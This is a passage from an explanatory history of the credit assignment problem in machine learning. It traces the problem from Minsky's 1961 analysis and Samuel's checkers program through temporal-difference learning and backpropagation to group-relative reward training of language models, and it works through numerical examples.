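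An idealized case shows how much this could shorten the search. A machine starts with 10 elementary operations, and its final task needs 64 of them in the right order. Blind search would face 10^64 possible sequences. Suppose instead that a teacher sets six problems. The machine can solve each one by joining two methods it already has, and it keeps each solution as a new method. The first solution is two operations long, the second four, and the sixth 64. The machine has 10 methods to choose from on the first problem, which gives 100 possible pairs, 11 on the second, which gives 121, and 15 on the sixth, which gives 225. In all, it tries at most 955 pairs. When a pair fails, the fault lies in how the machine joined the two methods, because each has already worked.

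Minsky saw a similar pattern in engineering. Claude Shannon had shown that an average switching function of n variables requires about 2^n/n contacts, or about 36 million for 30 variables. Engineers nevertheless built large and interesting machines with far fewer. Minsky presumed this was because they composed the machines from functions that had already proved useful. There was also some evidence from the Logic Theory machine, an earlier theorem-proving program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, which seemed quite sensitive to the order in which it received its problems.

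Minsky saw only two alternatives to a good training sequence. Designers could give the machine advanced resources at the start, or it could rely on "fantastic exploratory processes" of a kind perhaps found only in the history of evolution. He doubted that even evolution had worked by unaided trial and error. Following the biologist C. D. Darlington, he suggested that living things must have developed, early on, special ways of handling groups of genes that together solved part of a problem.

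A poor sequence of early problems could do lasting damage. Once a machine has selected certain properties as important, it may store its memories in terms of them and base later concepts on them. If other properties turn out to be better, it has to translate the old records or throw them away. Minsky therefore wanted designers to choose a machine's early problems "very shrewdly".

### Who supplies the subgoals?

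The trainer needs to know much more than in the simple scheme, where the trainer only had to recognize success. Rewarding subgoals requires knowing which intermediate results lead towards a solution, and designing a training sequence requires a fair idea of how each solution builds on the last. That knowledge may not exist for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

A trainer may also reward the wrong things. A chess machine rewarded for every capture would learn quickly, but it would learn to avoid sacrifices that win games. Newell's rule offers some protection, because it reinforces subgoals only when the machine achieves the goal above them. But when the machine achieves a goal with five subgoals, the rule reinforces all five, including any that didn't help. The machine still has to find out which ones mattered, though it has five candidates instead of a million.

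Minsky hoped that machines would eventually do some of this work themselves. A machine whose abilities matured slowly might choose its own training sequence from a complex environment, because at first it could attempt only simple things. Newell, Shaw and Simon had proposed using GPS to find its own table of differences, which Minsky thought was perhaps the first specific plan for a program to improve its own methods. GPS would need a way to test whether a new table was better than the old one. If the test relied on the proofs completed afterward, GPS would also need a way to determine how much of each success to credit to the table.

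## What did later research on learning make of the statement?

Few researchers worked on Minsky's question in the twenty years after he posed it. Barto found that learning by trial and error largely disappeared from machine learning research, partly because many people thought they were studying it when they were studying learning from correct answers. A network that learns to classify pictures receives the right answer for each picture, so there is no late reward to divide among earlier choices. Most other research turned to programs that manipulated symbols and did not learn.

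Samuel kept working on checkers, and by 1967 he thought it had been a mistake to make his scoring polynomial linear, because it gave a feature the same weight whatever the rest of the board looked like. He replaced it with "signature tables", which store a value for each combination of a few features. The groups had to be small, because a single table for 27 features with three possible values each would need about 7.6 trillion entries, while nine tables of three features would need 243 in total. The program could now give credit to a combination of features, which Minsky had thought was impossible with a sum of independent votes. It played much better but still could not outplay masters. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail.

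Programs that solved problems by symbolic search could assign credit more easily. They could first find a complete solution and then compare each step they had tried with the steps on the successful path. In LEX, a 1983 program by Tom Mitchell, Paul Utgoff and Ranan Banerji that learned to solve integrals, a component called the critic marked steps on the solution path as good examples and steps that led away from it as bad ones. This method works only if the program can reach a solution before it has learned much, which Minsky doubted was possible for hard problems.

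John Holland's "bucket brigade" could assign credit before a solution was complete. In Holland's systems, rules bid for the right to act, and a rule that wins passes its bid to the rules that acted just before it. The last rule in a successful chain receives the outside reward and can bid more the next time, so the rule before it receives more too. Over many runs, the reward passes back to the start of the chain.

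### Minsky's second diagnosis of SNARC

Minsky returned to the problem in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), which opens with Newell's passage about win, lose or draw. He explained SNARC's failure more specifically this time. A machine of limited size has to use the same parts for different purposes. In a complicated maze, one unit might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one later. A reward at the end made both suggestions more likely, and the good and bad effects tended to cancel out.

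Minsky also described the dilemma behind SNARC's capacitors. If a reward strengthens only the last few moves, the machine learns only short solutions, but if it strengthens earlier moves as well, it strengthens bad ones too. He now added that strengthening earlier moves also erases things the machine had already learned.

The dilemma concerns actions taken at different times, while the cancelling concerns the parts of the machine that produce an action. A group at the University of Massachusetts had already given the two difficulties separate names.

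### Dividing the problem in two

*Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986) used a chess game to define two credit assignment problems. Temporal credit assignment divides the final result among the moves, and structural credit assignment divides the credit for one move among the parts of the player that helped choose it. Anderson took the names from Sutton's doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), and noted that Donald Waterman had drawn the same distinction in 1970, in work on a program that learned to bet at poker.

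The group's best-known experiment dealt with the temporal part of the problem and largely avoided the structural part. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each moment the learner pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. It received −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track, and 0 otherwise. A failure could follow a long series of pushes, and the signal did not show which of them had been wrong.

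The learner had two parts. One chose the pushes, and the other, now usually called the critic, learned to predict future penalties. A push that lowered the predicted penalty earned credit immediately, without waiting for the pole to fall. The system consistently learned to balance the pole.

Its designers had made the structural problem easy, however. They divided the states of the cart and pole into 162 regions and gave each region its own entry, so the learner worked much like a lookup table. Correcting the entry for one region did not change the others, so the cancelling Minsky had seen in SNARC could hardly occur.

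### Learning from successive predictions

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) analyzed the critic's method separately from any particular machine. A temporal-difference method corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday changes it to 75 per cent. The forecaster can then raise the estimate for days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

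In the simplest case, the learner stores a value V for each situation, its estimate of the reward still to come. After moving to a situation with value V′ and receiving reward r, it replaces V with

V + α(r + V′ − V)

where α, the step size, determines how far each correction goes. If V is 0.5, V′ is 0.8, there is no reward and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.53.

Samuel's delta compared scores in much the same way, but his program never tied its last score to the actual result. Sutton's method does this by treating the outcome as the final prediction. Suppose a game always passes through positions A, B and C and ends in a win worth 1. If α is 0.5 and all values start at 0, they change as follows.

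| After game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Credit takes three games to reach A. Sutton's method can speed this up by using each change in prediction to correct earlier predictions too, with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ for each step back. With λ = 0.8, the first win would raise C by 0.5, B by 0.4 and A by 0.32. This resembles the fading charge in SNARC's capacitors, except that SNARC spread only the trainer's reward, while this method spreads every change in prediction.

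Sutton showed that a system can learn as well from successive changes in its predictions as from waiting for the outcome. If the forecast chance of rain on Saturday is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.6, and it rains (counted as 1), the changes are +0.25, −0.15 and +0.4. They add up to 0.5, the error in the first forecast. For predictions that are weighted sums of features, he proved that with λ = 1 the method makes the same total changes to the weights over a sequence as a standard method that waits for the outcome. It also needs much less memory.

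The method also removes one danger that Minsky saw in secondary reinforcement, at least when each situation has its own stored value. A machine could not keep rewarding itself by ringing bells, because under Sutton's rule reinforcement comes from a change in prediction. The prediction rises when the bell rings and falls by the same amount when no food follows, so the net reinforcement over a full cycle is zero. Each time no food follows, the bell's stored value also falls.

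But the prediction can rise for reasons other than the last action, so a player can still get undeserved credit for an opponent's blunder, as happened in Samuel's program. Sutton's proofs of convergence also covered only special cases.

The group's early work grew out of theories of animal learning and the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that individual neurons seek a kind of pleasure. Its members recognized the connections to Minsky and Samuel only afterwards. Sutton and Barto have since called Minsky's 1961 paper particularly influential and said that all reinforcement learning methods are, in a sense, directed at the problem he named there.

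### Dividing credit inside a network

Structural credit is hardest to assign in a network with hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. A teacher can tell whether the output is wrong but usually does not know what a hidden unit should have done. As Anderson pointed out, a change in one layer can cancel or reverse the effect of a change in another. Sending the same reward to every unit helps little at first, because a hidden unit with weak connections to the output has so little influence on the reward that its contribution cannot be detected.

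Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in the mid-1980s, calculates that contribution. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying the effects along each connection. Suppose raising a weight by 0.01 raises a hidden unit's output by 0.02, and the network's output rises three times as much as the hidden unit's. The network's output then rises by 0.06. If the output was too high, the weight should fall by an amount that depends on its effect on the error. One backward pass calculates this effect for every weight.

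The calculation requires every step from the weight to the error to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in one quantity produces a small, calculable change in the next. Minsky had considered a machine that adjusts the inputs of a "black box" to raise its output, and wrote that the machine could not use differentiation because it had no mathematical description of the box. Designers of a network have such a description of the network but usually not of the world outside it, and a win at chess is not a smooth function of the moves. Backpropagation can therefore show how to make a move more likely, but something else has to determine whether the move was good.

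Anderson combined the two answers. He replaced the table of 162 regions with networks that received the position and speed of the cart and pole directly. Sutton's method supplied credit over time, and backpropagation divided it among the hidden units. Networks with a hidden layer learned to balance the pole, while those without one did not. He found the same difference with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The experiments showed that one system could assign both kinds of credit, though the tasks were small and Anderson acknowledged that an experimenter who tunes an algorithm's settings in effect becomes part of the learning process.

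### A test of training sequences

Oliver Selfridge, Sutton and Barto also used the pole-balancing system to test Minsky's advice about graded problems directly, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985). Selfridge had named the mesa phenomenon with Minsky. The three researchers compared learning a hard version of the task from the start with learning an easier version first. They counted how many times the system failed before it kept the pole up for 10,000 time steps, or about 3.3 minutes.

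| Final task | Failures when learned directly | Failures with easier tasks first |
|---|---|---|
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |

For the short track, practicing on tracks of 4.8, 4, 3 and then 2 meters cut the system's total number of failures by at least two-thirds. With the heavy pole, however, practicing on the light pole first caused as many failures as it prevented, so it helped only if someone wanted the system to balance the light pole anyway. A training sequence can therefore greatly reduce the number of failures during learning, but an easier first problem is not necessarily good preparation.

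### The forecast in footnote 36

Minsky expected research on neural nets to yield useful components, but he did not expect networks to become the main way of solving hard problems. In footnote 36 of the 1961 paper, he contrasted this research, in which people studied how far a machine could get with little initial structure, with work on artificial intelligence, in which designers used everything they knew. He expected that the brain-like systems "will never threaten to compete with their more deliberately designed contemporaries".

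The forecast was wrong. By 2026, large neural networks outperformed other programs at most of the tasks Minsky had discussed, including writing computer programs and proving theorems. Their designers specify how the units connect and how the network learns, but training supplies nearly all the knowledge.

Minsky's remark about components fits some of the successes. DeepMind's Go programs, which Barto listed among the most impressive uses of reinforcement learning, combined networks with a designed search through possible moves, a descendant of Samuel's look-ahead. But in a language model, the network is the main problem solver, and designers add search or other tools around it. Minsky gave no detailed argument for his forecast, and in 1961 nobody had an effective way to train many layers of hidden units or enough computing power to do so on a large scale.

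### One reward for every token

Some of these networks learn from a reward scheme very close to the one Minsky doubted. A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (2025) with a "group-relative" method, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer receives one score. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token in that answer.

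Suppose the model writes eight answers. The two right answers score 1 and the six wrong ones score 0, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a right answer gets a credit of about +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. If a right answer contains a false start that the model later corrected, the tokens in the false start also get about +1.73.

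Minsky had accepted equal shares of credit only where decisions are sufficiently independent, and the tokens of an argument depend on one another. But in a language model, only the tokens share credit equally. Backpropagation divides the credit for each token unequally among the network's weights, according to their effects. Training also changes the probability of a token given all the text before it, so the same word can become more likely in one context and less likely in another. SNARC's units and the instructions in Friedberg's program had a single setting for all contexts, which is why good and bad uses cancelled out.

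Learning with equal credit still takes many answers. Suppose a model makes a certain choice half the time, and that choice raises its chance of a right answer from 45 to 55 per cent. It takes about 400 answers for this difference to reach twice its standard error. A difference of one percentage point takes about 40,000. A trainer can assign credit more precisely by returning to the moment of the choice and having the model finish the answer several times from each alternative. If the choice changes the chance of success from 25 to 75 per cent at that point, about 16 completions are enough. But these completions take computing time, and the trainer has to select which of thousands of moments to examine.

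The method also depends on the model succeeding some of the time. If all eight answers are wrong, each score equals the average and no token gets any credit. A model that is right once in four attempts will produce at least one right answer in about 90 per cent of groups of eight. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts will produce none in more than 99.9 per cent of groups. Such a model would nearly always be in the situation Minsky compared to a flat mesa, where a search can't tell which direction leads to improvement.

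Pretraining gets a language model off Minsky's mesa before it learns from rewards, by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Minsky had allowed that a machine might do without a graded training sequence if it had "advanced resources, given initially". Pretraining fits this exception well for the reward stage, since the model begins that stage with enough knowledge to solve some problems and needs rewards mainly to make its successful methods more frequent.

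The exception fits the whole system less well, because nobody built that knowledge into the network. The network learned it by predicting text, a task in which the correct answer is available at every token, so there was no delayed reward to divide. Minsky noticed this advantage of prediction in 1961, when he proposed a unit that could check its forecasts without a trainer. He expected such a unit to assist a machine that learned from reward, but language models do most of their learning through prediction, before they receive any reward.
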